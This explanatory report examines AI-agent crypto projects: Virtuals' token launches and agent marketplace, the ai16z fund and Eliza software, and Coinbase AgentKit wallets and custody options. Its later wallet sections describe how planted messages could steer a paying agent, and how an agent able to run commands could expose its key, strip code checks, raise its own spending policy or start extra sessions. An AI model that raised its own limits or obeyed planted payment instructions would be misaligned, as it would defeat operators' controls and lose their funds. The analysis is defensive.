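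According to Bankless, a crypto newsletter, the other shares of the supply are 50% for development, treasury and marketing and 12.5% for the liquidity pool. With this split, the presale tokens triple in value on paper as soon as trading opens. If presale buyers pay 42,000 VIRTUAL for 37.5% of the supply, the whole supply is worth 112,000 VIRTUAL at that price. The pool then pairs the same 42,000 VIRTUAL with only 12.5% of the supply, which raises the value of the whole supply to 336,000 VIRTUAL.

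The buyers as a group, though, could not collect that gain from the pool. They held three times as many tokens as the pool did, so if they all sold and no one new bought, they would get back only 31,500 of the 42,000 VIRTUAL they had paid. Those who sold first would profit at the expense of those who sold last, which helps explain why Genesis penalised early sellers. DWF Labs counted more than 8,300 addresses using the system by early May and reported that the price of VIRTUAL had doubled in the second half of April.

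Genesis lasted about six months. It gave teams no direct way to raise money, according to Bankless, and had limited protection against bots. On 7 October, Miller (2025) reported on its successor, Unicorn, in *Unicorn Launches New Tokenization Framework for AI Agents*. Unicorn went back to open trading from a low starting price with no cap on purchases. To deter bots, it taxed the first trades at 99% and lowered the tax over time to 1%. On the 2024 curve, a bot that paid 2,000 VIRTUAL under a 99% tax would get 0.3% of the supply instead of 24.8%. The platform used the tax to buy back the agent's token.

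By January 2026 Virtuals offered Unicorn alongside two other launch types. MEXC, a crypto exchange, describes the simplest, Pegasus, as a bonding curve with nearly all the supply going to liquidity and no reserved allocations. *Understanding the New Modular Features of Virtuals Protocol for Crypto Launches* (Miller, 2026) reports that founders could choose among four modules by June. One module, 60 Days, lets founders decide after a trial period whether to commit to the project. If they decline, Coin Bureau explains, the platform winds down the pool and buyers may get partial refunds. This was the first of these rules to cover what happens when an agent's maker loses interest, and it arrived after most of the agents had launched.

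### Paying agents for work

To give agents customers, Virtuals built the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), a set of contracts through which agents hire one another. For example, a trading agent that wants a market report finds a research agent in a public registry and creates a job. The research agent proposes a price, and the trading agent pays that amount into escrow, where a contract holds it until the job is over. The contract pays the research agent if the trading agent approves the report and returns the money if the trading agent rejects it. A separate evaluator, which may also be an agent, can make that decision instead.

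Escrow deals with the risk that one side takes the money or the work and leaves, but it doesn't help an evaluator tell a good report from a bad one. Forkast points out that the system's permanent record of completed jobs is only as reliable as the evaluators, who may have their own reasons to approve the work.

Coin Bureau's review, citing Virtuals' unaudited statistics, reports that agents had completed 2.28 million jobs and earned $4.08 million in total revenue by 7 October 2026, or $1.79 a job. Ethy AI, an agent that automates blockchain transactions for its users, accounts for about 1.1 million of the jobs and $572,800 of the revenue, or 52 cents a job. Axelrod had earned about $28,100. These figures are revenue before computing and other expenses.

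Virtuals' preferred measure, "agentic GDP", is far less informative because it can include the value of the assets agents trade as well as the fees they charge. If an agent charges $1 to swap $1,000 of tokens, it may add $1,001 to the total while earning $1. Swapping the money back would add the same amount again.

The platform's income from trading is separate. On the standard route, people who trade an agent's token pay a 1% fee. Before graduation, the fee goes to Virtuals' treasury, according to TokenRadar's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)*, which cites the project's whitepaper. After graduation, 70% goes to the agent's creator and 30% to Virtuals. Coin Bureau says the 30% goes to the treasury, while TokenRadar says it funds incentives to use ACP. Under this rule, Virtuals would receive both shares for an agent it created itself, such as Luna.

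| Kind of income | Who pays | Who receives it | Amount reported in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading and launch fees | People trading and launching tokens | Creators and Virtuals | $529,198 in 30 days, of which Virtuals kept $159,883 |
| Services through ACP | People and other agents | The agents that do the work | $4.08 million in total |
| Revenue Network, a reward scheme announced in February 2026 | Virtuals | Agents that qualify | Up to $1 million a month |

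ACP has been running for more than 18 months, so its agents have earned less than $230,000 a month on average. Trading fees brought in more than twice that in the latest month, even though the market had shrunk severely. Because the fee is a percentage of the value traded, the collapse in agent token prices in 2025 would have cut fee income by roughly 90% or more if the number of tokens traded had stayed the same. New launches now contribute very little, since tokens still on the bonding curve had $256,616 of trading in a week, which yields about $11,000 a month at a 1% fee.

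The reward scheme makes the service figures harder to interpret. A developer who controls two agents can have one hire the other, approve the work and get the payment back, less any fees. The job then counts as revenue, and Forkast argues that incentives of this size can make such simulated business profitable. The amount of simulated business is unknown. Published figures don't include the number of returning customers or how many would remain without the rewards.

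### The case for services

Virtuals expects agents to replace a large part of human labour, according to *버추얼 프로토콜(VIRTUAL)* (2025), an introduction to the token by the Korean exchange Coinone that lists the whitepaper as a reference. The company argues that these agents will need to trade with people and with each other without asking permission, and that a blockchain lets them do so. Developers can sell tokens to the public at the start to pay for development and improve the agent in response to users, and investors do well if the agent does. On this view, the speculation of 2024 was a way to attract people and capital before the services existed.

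Some evidence supports this. Virtuals did build the marketplace, and agents on it have completed many paid jobs at prices so low that card fees would be a serious obstacle. The business has also moved beyond agents that only talk. Tiger Research reported in 2026 that Virtuals, which had previously relied on fees from issuing and trading tokens, had extended its funding to robotics companies.

But services could succeed without much benefit to token buyers. Developers can now sell an agent's work through ACP without issuing a token, and customers can pay in USDC instead of VIRTUAL. A buyer of an agent's token in 2024 was betting that the agent would earn money and that some of it would benefit the token's holders. Axelrod's token had a peak market capitalisation of $22.7 million, according to Yu and colleagues, about 800 times the agent's reported ACP revenue to date. Forkast valued LUNA,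 the token that started the rush, at $5.3 million in 2026.

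## ai16z and Eliza: an investment fund said to be run by an agent

In October 2024, while Virtuals was starting to sell tokens in individual agents, the programmer Shaw Walters sold tokens in a fund whose money an agent was supposed to invest. He called the fund ai16z, after the venture capital firm a16z, and modelled the agent on Marc Andreessen, who had sent Truth Terminal its bitcoin three months earlier. By January 2025 the fund's token had a market capitalisation of $2.72 billion, more than a hundred times the value of the fund's assets. Walters also released the agent's software, Eliza, for anyone to copy.

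### The plan

Walters, who usually goes by Shaw, described himself in the notes *ai16z week1* as a programmer and entrepreneur who had worked on autonomous agents for several years. He launched the fund on 24 October on Daos.fun, a new platform for pooled investment. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) explains the arrangement. Buyers pay into a fund and receive tokens, and the fund's creator trades with their money for a set period. If the fund does well, buyers can then exchange their tokens for its assets. They can also sell the tokens at any time. The end date for ai16z was 24 October 2025. In an interview translated as ChainCatcher's *Dialogue with ai16z founder Shaw* (2024), Shaw said that the sale reached its target of 4,420 SOL in 20 minutes.

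The project called itself a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, a group whose token holders vote on shared decisions. Members who held enough tokens could give investment tips to the agent, "AI Marc", in a private chat. ai16z's *X Space Notes*, a record of the project's public audio sessions, describes how the agent would weigh these tips. A member would name a token and state a level of confidence, and the software would then track the token's price and calculate how much the agent would have made. Good tips would raise the member's trust score and bad ones would lower it, with the largest penalties for confident tips that failed. Holding more ai16z would also increase a member's influence, so a large holder with a poor record could still have some.

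The scores came from simulated trades, according to elizaOS's *Marc AIndreeson*, the project's page about the agent. The page lists gaming and collusion among the risks. For example, under the constant-product rule, if the agent spends $10,000 on a token whose pool holds $50,000, it pays an average of 20% more per token than the quoted price and pushes that price up by 44%. A member who owned the token before recommending it could then sell at the higher price and leave the agent with a loss. Shaw answered that anyone who abused the agent's trust would lose credibility, but this only deters people who expect to gain more from future tips than from one dishonest one.

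### Who made the trades

The agent could not trade when the fund launched. On 25 October, Shaw was still writing the code for swapping tokens, partly in front of a live audience. Two days later, he and a co-host said that the agents ran on test servers and developers' own computers. They said they would test the infrastructure first, then run simulated trades, then real ones.

The fund's page on Daos.fun nevertheless described it as "fully managed" by the agent. Protos objected in *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* that people were doing the trading and that a human controlled the private keys. The project's own notes support this, since they describe keys outside the developers' control as a future goal. Protos also reported that the fund's assets had fallen from about $96 million to $37 million, but the first figure was the token's peak market capitalisation,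 and the second was probably a market capitalisation too. The Block put the assets at about $1 million, mostly in degenai, the token of Shaw's earlier agent Degen Spartan AI.

In a recap dated 1 November, elizaOS (2024) still listed autonomous trading as a goal. The recap also says that an investor who held 16% of all ai16z tokens had given up most of them to pay for development and kept about 5%. The money for creators went into a multi-signature wallet, which pays out only when several people sign.

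In the interview ChainCatcher published on 12 December, Shaw said that AI Marc was trading. The agent was in closed testing and managed about $8 million in some 800 tokens. The project's page on AI Marc gives rules for what it calls the liquidation phase. For tokens with less than $500,000 of trading a day, the software sold at most $500 at a time, with at least five hours between sales. For more heavily traded tokens, it waited for someone to buy and then sold 20% to 40% of the amount bought. The project put 70% of the profits into ai16z tokens and had bought more than 200,000 of them.

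These rules limit how far each sale pushes down the price, but a simple script can follow them without a language model. elizaOS's *Frequently Asked Questions* also said that people would influence the agents' decisions to buy and sell "for now". Yu and colleagues classed ai16z as an active trader but could not verify whether software or a person had started its transactions. People therefore seem to have done all the trading in October, and by December software was probably selling some tokens by fixed rules. There is no good evidence of how many investments the language model chose.

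### Inside the software

Shaw and his collaborators described the agent's software in a paper published in January 2025, when the token was near its peak. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) presents the software as a set of replaceable parts around a runtime, the program that coordinates them. A developer can make a new agent by writing a character file and choosing plugins.

| Part | What it does | Example for a trading agent |
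|---|---|---|
| Character file | Describes the agent's personality, background and style, and names the language model | An investor's biography and sample conversations |
| Client | Connects the agent to a platform | Discord or X |
| Provider | Adds current information to the text the model reads | Wallet balances, token prices, trust scores |
| Action | Carries out a task that the model has chosen | Swapping one token for another |
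| Evaluator | Extracts information from conversations for later use | Updating the agent's memory of a member's tips |
| Plugin | Bundles new actions, providers and evaluators | Trading on Solana |

An Eliza agent can trade only if it has a trading plugin. Yu and colleagues counted more than 90 plugins in the project's registry. They point out that outsiders can't see which plugins a particular agent uses, even though the software is public.

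When a member of the Discord group recommends a token to an agent with the Solana plugin, the Discord client passes the message to the runtime, which stores it and retrieves relevant earlier messages from memory. Providers add the wallet's contents, market prices and trust information. The language model receives all this along with the character description and the available actions. To buy the token, the model selects an action called EXECUTE_SWAP. The action has alternative names, such as TRADE_TOKENS, which help the software match different wordings to the same task.

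Ordinary code carries out the remaining steps. In Gao and colleagues' example, the swap action checks the trust score for the proposed trade and stops if the score is below a minimum. The plugin can also calculate how much SOL to spend, with separate amounts for low, medium and high conviction. The software then gets a route for the trade from Jupiter, a Solana exchange service, and builds a transaction. A slippage setting limits how much worse than expected the final price may be. The wallet signs and broadcasts the transaction, and an evaluator updates the agent's records.

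The trust check is stronger than an instruction in the model's prompt because the code applies it no matter how persuasive a message is. But the check is only as good as the scores, and attackers can try to corrupt the agent's stored memory. The operator also sets the minimum score and can remove the check. The project hoped to end this kind of operator control by moving its agents into secure enclaves.

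Gao and colleagues write that actions need careful validation because money may be at stake. Yet one of their three design principles is "Roughness is better", meaning they prefer a simple, slightly incomplete solution to a thorough one that is hard to maintain. This let them add features quickly but left much of the safety work to developers who used the software.

Shaw told his interviewers that Eliza's technology was not particularly outstanding. He credited its popularity to its use of TypeScript, a common language among web developers, and to its free connection to X. Eliza connected through the same interface as an ordinary web browser, which avoided the $5,000 monthly fee for official access.

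The paper reports one standard test result, on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning, web browsing and the use of tools. Three Eliza agents voting on each answer averaged 19.42%, with 32.21% on the easiest level and 4.36% on the hardest. The best system in the paper's comparison, Langfun, scored 49.33%. These results are now dated, because scores depend heavily on the language model and developers can connect Eliza to newer ones. GAIA doesn't test trading. For blockchain work, Gao and colleagues offered a checklist of what an agent should be able to do, but no scores.

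The paper measures adoption by the combined market capitalisation of projects using Eliza, which it reports was over $20 billion on 1 January 2025. This figure may overstate adoption because it counts the full market value of every partner's token, including those of large projects for which an Eliza agent may have been a minor addition.

### A token worth 118 times the fund's assets

The fund's assets grew from about $1 million to a peak of $22.96 million, while its token's market capitalisation rose from under $100 million to $2.717 billion.

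| Date | Market capitalisation of ai16z | Assets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2024 | $96.6 million at its highest | About $1 million | The Block |
| December 2024 | Not given | About $8 million | Shaw, in ChainCatcher |
| Peaks, with the token's on 9 January 2025 | $2.717 billion | $22.96 million | Yu and colleagues |
| 30 November 2025 | Not given | $138,957 | Yu and colleagues |

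The growth in assets is poor evidence of investing skill. Like Truth Terminal, the fund held donated tokens, and its holdings could rise in price without it making any trades. Its three largest holdings in Yu and colleagues' data were degenai, fxn and ai16z itself. The fund also spent its 1% management fee on degenai, which would have raised the paper value of its existing holding.

At the two peaks, the token was worth 118 times the assets. In an exchange-traded fund, dealers can usually correct such a gap by delivering assets to the fund, receiving new shares and selling them at the higher price. They couldn't do this with ai16z because new tokens required a vote of the DAO. Holders had no reason to redeem early either, since they could sell their tokens on the market for far more than their share of the assets. By January traders could bet against the token through contracts on Binance,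 a large exchange, but they would lose money if the price rose further before it fell.

Buyers were also paying for more than the fund. Bankless' *ai16zs bullish restructure* describes plans for a blockchain designed for AI, which would tie the token to payments between agents. Many people hoped this would let ai16z benefit from Eliza's popularity, although developers could use Eliza for free without owning the token. Some holders valued access to AI Marc's chat group, and others expected to resell at a higher price. A buyer at the peak who relied only on redemption would have needed the assets to grow another 118-fold by October to break even.

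By 30 November 2025, the recorded assets had fallen by 99.4% from their peak. The fund didn't necessarily lose that much by trading. Yu and colleagues' figures still showed a large overall profit for the treasury at the end of February 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a balance of $138,957 unless assets had left the wallet. Their method treats any fall in a wallet's holdings as a sale at that day's price. If someone moved tokens to another wallet after their price had risen, the study would record a profit even though no money came in.

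Such a transfer may have happened because the project had promised to distribute its donated tokens to holders on 24 October 2025, five weeks before the low balance. Yu and colleagues do not trace where the assets went. In March 2026, a project summary by elizaOS (2026) recommended public dashboards, time locks and receipts for the treasury, so that unexplained movements would not damage trust.

The Eliza team told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight and specialist information. The team had originally aimed to combine social media sentiment, blockchain data and private tips into trading signals for small memecoins, where a well-informed buyer might act before the price moved. It now saw the agent mainly as a way to collect and use what people knew. This view suits a team that wants to build a marketplace for tips, but it is more credible because it also undercuts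 the fund's original advertising. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which most language model agents failed to beat buying and holding large American stocks for four months, though newer models may do better.

### A new name and a new token

The project changed its name to ElizaOS in January 2025 to avoid confusion with a16z. In the notice on its website, elizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents*, the team said the change would remove risks associated with the old brand and allow partnerships that had been on hold. It promised that the fund's assets and governance would not change. On the website, the team gave the fund's investment area as "Memes, for now" and claimed more than $25 million in assets, somewhat above the peak that Yu and colleagues later measured.

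The token kept its old name until the autumn. Miller (2025), in *Eliza Labs Transitions to $elizaOS*, reported on 25 September that Eliza Labs, the company behind the software, was replacing ai16z with a new token called elizaOS. The new token would work on several blockchains, including Solana, Base and Ethereum, and the company presented it as infrastructure for running agents. People had first bought ai16z as a share in an investment fund, and the announcement came a month before that fund's end date. Miller still referred to a $20 billion ecosystem, the same figure as in January, although the prices of AI-agent tokens had since collapsed.

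The exchange seems to have left some holders unhappy, because the March 2026 summary lists recovering trust after the migration as a priority. The project was still active and was working on a paid cloud service for running agents. Newcomers kept asking for a whitepaper, the document in which a token project usually sets out its plans. According to another March summary by elizaOS (2026), the project had a development roadmap and the 2025 paper instead. Interest in trading also continued. In the project's Discord discussions on 25 March, one person was exploring autonomous trading agents and another asked whether anyone had built one, according to a digest also by elizaOS (2026). Nobody answered, though a single day's chat is weak evidence about what developers had achieved.

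### The suspension from X

X suspended the accounts of Eliza Labs and Shaw in June 2025. On 27 August they sued X in a federal court in California, accusing it of fraud and antitrust violations (Agraz, 2025, *Eliza Labs Sues X Corp, Alleging Fraud and Antitrust Violations*).

Eliza Labs said that X demanded $600,000 a year for a licence after meetings in February, although Eliza Labs already paid X more than $20,000 a year. CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization* reports that, after the suspension, X allegedly asked for detailed technical documents as a condition of restoring the accounts. Eliza Labs claimed that X used the documents to develop similar products at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, including talking animated characters. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s X* identifies one of these as Ani, a companion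 chatbot that xAI released in July.

The timing alone is weak evidence of copying. July was only a month after the suspension, which is little time to build such a product from scratch, and Eliza's code was already public. The claim would be stronger if Eliza Labs had shared important private information at the February meetings or soon afterwards.

X's side is harder to assess because it did not immediately comment when Reuters asked, according to PYMNTS. It had sent Eliza Labs a cease-and-desist order before the suit. Shaw had publicly credited Eliza's success partly to avoiding X's fees, which at $5,000 a month would have come to $60,000 a year for one customer. X could reasonably object to a company that helped many developers avoid those fees, but the licence it allegedly demanded cost ten times as much. Eliza Labs called the demand a pretext for excluding small developers and open-source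 competitors, according to MLex (2025), a legal news service.

X won the first procedural dispute. Eliza Labs had agreed to terms specifying where lawsuits must take place, and in October the Californian court sent the case to Texas, as Law360's *Eliza Labs, Inc. et al v. X Corporation* (2025) records. In November Eliza Labs filed a revised complaint that also named xAI. In December the two sides agreed to drop all claims, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents*. The Texas court then granted Eliza Labs' request to dismiss its antitrust claims with prejudice, so it cannot bring them again. The court did not decide whether X had broken the law.

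The suspension gave X no power over the fund's tokens, and developers could still run Eliza agents on Discord or Telegram. But the project could not take its X followers with it, and Eliza Labs said its removal had damaged customer relationships and slowed its growth. Degen Spartan AI was also designed to take trading ideas from X, so banning such an agent would cut off its information as well as its publicity.

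The effect of the ban is hard to separate from that of the 2025 crash in AI-agent tokens. The risk from a ban is clearer for agents such as Truth Terminal and Luna, whose social media posts drew buyers to their tokens. Self-custody would stop a company from freezing such an agent's SOL, but a social network could still cut it off from the people who send it money or buy its token.

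## AgentKit and other kits that give agents wallets

On 8 November 2024, two weeks after the ai16z launch, Coinbase released AgentKit, open-source software that gives a wallet and a set of payment tools to an agent built on almost any language model. Days earlier, Truth Terminal had been unable to sign a transaction. Coinbase's *Introducing AgentKit* (2024) carried the slogan "Every AI Agent Deserves a Wallet" and promised developers a working agent in less than five minutes.

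### What the developer supplies

AgentKit is a library that developers add to their own programs. To set it up, the developer supplies an API key, which identifies their Coinbase account; a "wallet secret", which authorises signing; and the name of a network. The developer also needs access to a language model. If the developer doesn't give the address of an existing wallet, AgentKit has Coinbase create one. The Python version uses a test network by default, so a beginner's first agent handles practice coins with no monetary value.

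The developer then chooses the agent's tools. According to Coinbase's *Agents Actions*, every agent starts with three, which look up the wallet's details, check its balance and transfer the network's own currency. The developer can add others with a line or two of code each, including tools for transferring any token, swapping one token for another and creating a memecoin sold along a bonding curve. Other tools let the agent post on X, rent processors and run commands on a remote server. A hobbyist could therefore assemble an agent that launches a token, advertises it and pays for computing.

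### From a request to a signature

The language model receives each tool's name, short description and list of required inputs as text. The steps below show how the model would send 0.01 ether from a wallet that Coinbase hosts. Coinbase's *Security* describes the signing stage, which starts at the third step.

1. The model returns the tool name native_transfer with an address and an amount.
2. AgentKit checks that the inputs have the right form and runs the tool's code, which calls the wallet provider, the part of the kit that deals with keys.
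3. The wallet provider sends the transaction to Coinbase with proof that it holds the wallet secret.
4. Inside a secure enclave, Coinbase's software checks the proof, decrypts the private key and signs.
5. The transaction goes to the blockchain, unless Coinbase finds the recipient on the US sanctions list and blocks it.
6. AgentKit gives the model the result as text.

The model never receives the private key or the wallet secret. But the second step checks only the form of the inputs, so it would accept a thief's address if the address were correctly formatted.

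The Solana Agent Kit, made by a company called SendAI, offers similar tools on Solana. SendAI's *Solana Agent Kit* advertises more than 60 actions, including trading, lending and launching tokens. In the sample code from TypingMind's *Solana Agent Kit*, the developer pastes the wallet's secret key into the program and adds plugins for the tools. A tutorial by CoinGecko, a crypto data company, also says the tool needs the user's private key to work properly. With the key, the program can sign transactions on its own machine without going through any company.

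The two kits differ less than their examples suggest, since AgentKit can also load a private key from the developer's machine and the Solana kit can work with wallets that keep the key elsewhere. Where operators keep the key matters much more than which kit they pick. Marino and Juels add that agents could in principle write tools like these kits themselves from public code libraries.

### Four ways to keep the key

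| Where the key is | Who can spend | Who can refuse | How to recover from a loss | If the provider closes the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a file on the operator's server | Anyone who can read the file | Nobody | From a backup only | There is no wallet provider |
| With a provider that signs on request | Anyone with working credentials | The provider | The operator replaces the credentials | The funds are stuck unless the operator has exported the key |
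| Split between operator and provider, with both needed | The two together | Either of them | From a backup of the lost share | The funds are stuck unless the operator has moved them |
| Behind a smart-contract account | The owner, and the agent within its limits | The contract, for payments beyond those limits | The owner replaces the agent's key | The owner can use another service, if the owner holds the owner's key |

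**Keeping the private key in a file on the server** is the simplest arrangement and gives the operator the most freedom, because no company has to approve payments. But no company can restore a lost key, and any intruder who reads the file can take everything in the wallet. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain agents, that agents often need access to users' private keys, which makes the agents a target. The risk is greater if the agent can also run commands on that server, because the model could then read the key into its context, and a stranger might prompt it to post the key.

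**With a provider that signs on request**, the operator holds credentials instead of the key, so a theft is easier to recover from. Coinbase's *Update Wallet Secret* tells operators who lose the secret to generate a new one on Coinbase's website, which immediately disables the old one. The blockchain address stays the same. But someone who takes over the operator's Coinbase account may also be able to generate a new secret, which is why Coinbase recommends a second login factor.

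The provider can also stop signing transactions. In its developer terms, Coinbase (2024) reserved the right to change, suspend or discontinue its tools. An operator can prepare for this by exporting the private key, which Coinbase's *CDP Server Wallets* lists as a feature for both Ethereum-type and Solana accounts. The payments company Stripe (2026) makes users of its non-custodial wallet solely responsible for exporting their keys. An operator who waits too long can lose access to the wallet. Magic, another wallet provider, warned in *Migrating from v1 to v2* that wallets still on its old system after 31 July 2026 would be permanently inaccessible.

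A **split key** is divided into shares held by different parties, who compute a signature together without revealing their shares, so the whole key never exists in one place. Coinbase's *Wallet Types* describes an older wallet of this kind, in which Coinbase held one share and the developer held the other, so neither could make a payment alone. Coinbase still warned that stolen API keys could put the funds at risk, presumably because the developer's server added its share automatically when a request looked genuine.

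Nobody could export the key from these wallets. An operator who wanted to leave had to send the funds to a new address, and Coinbase had to use its share of the key to sign that transfer. Coinbase announced in *Wallets API* that this generation of wallets would end on 2 February 2026 and urged users to migrate. Changing address is awkward for an agent whose admirers send it tokens, because some will keep sending them to the old address.

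Requiring two of three shares would let the group survive the loss or theft of any one. But a split doesn't always require separate parties to agree. Privy, a wallet provider, keeps one share in an enclave and the other on separate infrastructure that releases it only to the enclave, according to its *Secure enclaves*. A thief would have to break into both places, but the split itself gives the operator no share to withhold.

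**A smart-contract account** replaces a single key that can authorise anything with code that limits which signatures can authorise which payments. Shen and colleagues describe two Ethereum standards for this. Under ERC-4337, the agent signs an instruction and an outside service puts it into a transaction. The account's code checks the signature and any limits before making a payment. A sponsor can cover the network fee, so the account doesn't need ether. EIP-7702 lets an existing address adopt such code, but the address's original private key can still authorise anything, so the code doesn't protect an operator who gives that key to the agent.

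These accounts can also separate everyday spending from recovery. Crossmint's *Migrate to v1*, for example, describes a wallet with recovery methods, such as an email address, as well as signers. The account stays on the blockchain if the company that set it up closes. However, AgentKit lets the developer name a Coinbase-hosted wallet as the owner of a smart-contract account, and the owner's signature then still depends on Coinbase.

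### The label "self-custody"

Coinbase announced Agentic Wallets, a simpler product than AgentKit, on 11 February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. AgentKit is a set of tools for developers, whereas an Agentic Wallet is a ready-made wallet that an existing agent can operate through typed commands. The agent can hold USDC, pay for online services and trade tokens.

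Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes the wallet as a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent". The same page says that the private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure and that Coinbase screens every transfer and blocks some of them. Self-custody, as defined earlier, means that no outside company can sign for the funds or withhold them. The wallet doesn't meet that definition because Coinbase can refuse to sign. Circle can also stop a payment by freezing the USDC.

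Coinbase has a reasonable case on the other half of the definition, that the company cannot take the money. Its *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* says the unencrypted key is never exposed, even to Coinbase. If the enclave works as described, the company's staff cannot simply copy the key and spend the money, as they could with an ordinary custodial wallet. An operator who exports the key can then also pay without Coinbase. "Non-custodial" is often used in this weaker sense, which leaves largely open whether the company can delay or block payments.

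Coinbase has changed its name for the wallets more than once. It called the older split-key wallets "developer custodied". Coinbase's *Architecture Explained* once listed AgentKit's default wallet as "Server Wallet", and a later version lists it as a "non-custodial wallet".

Of the four arrangements, two pass the test. These are a key kept in the operator's own file and a smart-contract account whose owner holds the owner's key. Hosted signing fails unless the operator has exported the key, and a key split with a company fails because the company can withhold its share. In the arrangements that pass, the "self" in self-custody is the operator. Logging in to an Agentic Wallet likewise involves a code sent by email, so control of the wallet begins with whoever can read that inbox.

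### Spending rules

If a provider signs every request that comes with valid credentials, anyone who steals the credentials can empty the wallet. Coinbase's signing software therefore also applies rules, according to Amazon Web Services, whose enclaves Coinbase uses. Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* describes agents that may call only approved contracts and must stay under a spending cap for each address. Circle similarly lets users of its agent wallets set transfer limits and lists of approved recipients.

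Suppose an agent's wallet holds $10,000, and its rules allow it to pay up to $200 a day, only to recipients on a list. On the morning of day one, a stranger deceives the agent with a planted message. The operator notices on day three and stops the payments. An attacker who knows the limit will spend each day's allowance as soon as it becomes available, so the agent can lose $200 on each of the three days, or $600 in total. If the operator had acted before the third payment, the agent would have lost only $400.

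The list determines how much of the $600 the attacker can get. If it contains only the operator's suppliers, the attacker gets nothing, though the operator may have bought $600 of useless services. But if one supplier sells gift cards or computing time, the attacker can have the agent buy these for the attacker's account. An exchange on the list is even riskier, since the agent could buy a worthless token that the attacker created.

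| Rules | Most the agent can pay out by the end of day three | Most the attacker can get |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $200 a day, any recipient | $600 | $600 |
| Approved recipients, no daily limit | $10,000 | Nothing, if the attacker cannot profit from any of them |
| $200 a day, approved recipients | $600 | Nothing, if the attacker cannot profit from any of them, and otherwise up to $600 |

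These figures assume that the rules cover every way for money to leave the wallet. AgentKit includes a tool called approve, which gives another address permission to withdraw tokens from the wallet. Granting the permission moves no money, so a limit that counts only transfers would not block it. The attacker could then withdraw all $10,000 in a separate transaction that does not pass through the agent's signer. An operator needs to limit these permissions too, or leave the tool out.

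The period a spending cap covers also matters. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* describes caps per session and per transaction. With a cap of $200 per session, an agent that can start several sessions a day can spend more than $200 a day. Coinbase supplies agents with a login command, so an agent with access to the email inbox might be able to start new sessions itself. Over three days, going from one session a day to five would raise the possible loss from $600 to $3,000, unless another rule limited it.

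The same rules can restrain an agent that misbehaves without any attacker, for example by pursuing its goal in a way the operator never intended, but only if the agent can't change them. A rule in the model's instructions is the weakest kind because the model may not follow it. For example, one AgentKit tool pays for web services through the x402 protocol without a confirmation step. The model is instructed to use it only when "explicitly told to skip the confirmation flow", but a planted message can also give that instruction.

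A rule in the agent's own program is stronger, as with Eliza's trust check, but an agent that can edit files on its server may be able to remove it. Coinbase's wallet policies are stronger still because Coinbase applies them outside the agent's program. But developers can create those policies through Coinbase's API. If the operator leaves credentials that allow this on the agent's server, an agent that can run commands could raise its limit from $200 to $10,000 and then make one payment. The $600 bound would no longer hold, even though the signing software had enforced every rule correctly.

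Smart-contract accounts have the same weakness. In Coinbase's sample code for AgentKit, the developer gives the program either the owner's private key or credentials for a hosted wallet that acts as owner. The contract then authorizes the agent's payments as if the owner had made them. To restrict the agent, the operator has to keep the owner's key outside the program and give the agent a second key with fewer permissions.

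Even spending rules that the agent can't change only limit how fast it can lose money. If nobody checks the account, a limit of $200 a day still allows a loss of $73,000 in a year. A human who approves each payment can catch a bad one before it is sent, but the agent then loses much of the speed that makes it useful, and people who approve hundreds of small payments may stop reading them.

### Newer wallets and how many people use them

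Other companies had entered the business by 2026. MetaMask, which makes a popular Ethereum wallet, sells an Agent Wallet that checks transactions before signing. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, the company covers losses of up to $10,000 on transactions it has judged safe, subject to conditions. The guarantee gives MetaMask a financial reason to make the checks work, but does not show that they do.

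In May 2026, Coinbase introduced Base MCP, which lets people direct agents to make transactions from their Base wallets, according to Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026). The agent uses a person's existing account instead of a separate wallet, which conveniently keeps the trading history and holdings in one place. But the possible loss then depends on what the person has allowed the agent to do, whereas someone who puts $500 into a separate agent wallet can lose at most $500 from it, whatever its rules.

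Few independent usage figures are available. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, recorded 703 stars (user bookmarks) and 421 copies of AgentKit's code on GitHub in May 2025. *@coinbase/agentkit*, a page on the site of the software security company Socket, later showed about 2,100 weekly downloads of the JavaScript version. For the Solana kit, the Playbooks directory entry *Solana Agent Kit MCP server* lists 1,400 stars and 128,500 downloads, but gives no period for the downloads. At 2,100 a week, AgentKit would take more than a year to reach that total, but the comparison is unreliable because the figures come from different counters and exclude AgentKit's Python version.

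Download counts are also a poor guide to how many agents hold money. Automated systems often download a package again each time a developer rebuilds a program, and many people try a kit once on a test network. But a developer who downloads a kit once can run thousands of wallets.

Using blockchain records, Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations under ERC-8004, a standard that gives an agent a public identity on a blockchain and reached Ethereum in January 2026. Registering doesn't require an agent to hold or earn anything, and the survey found that the economic activity passing through these standards was still limited. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) see promise in crypto's low fees and in accounts that don't need a human owner. But they conclude that the industry has mostly shown that agents can pay with crypto, and hasn't yet measured whether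 this works better than the centralised alternatives.

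## Agents whose keys were sealed in hardware

A developer who gives an agent a wallet through AgentKit can still spend the agent's money. A few developers tried to make that impossible. The AI company Nous Research and the Teleport team at Flashbots, which develops Ethereum software, started an agent called tee_hee_he on 29 October 2024, ten days before Coinbase released AgentKit. They locked themselves out of its wallet and X account for a week. In December another project, Spore.fun, began launching agents that were supposed to rent their own servers and produce successors. Both projects kept the agents' keys in secure enclaves.

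### How an enclave proves what it runs

The agent tee_hee_he used Intel's TDX, a type of enclave that seals off an entire virtual machine (a software imitation of a complete computer) from the owner of the hardware. The agent's own program ran inside the enclave, and nobody outside had credentials for the wallet. The enclave behind Coinbase's hosted wallets, by contrast, signs for anyone with valid credentials.

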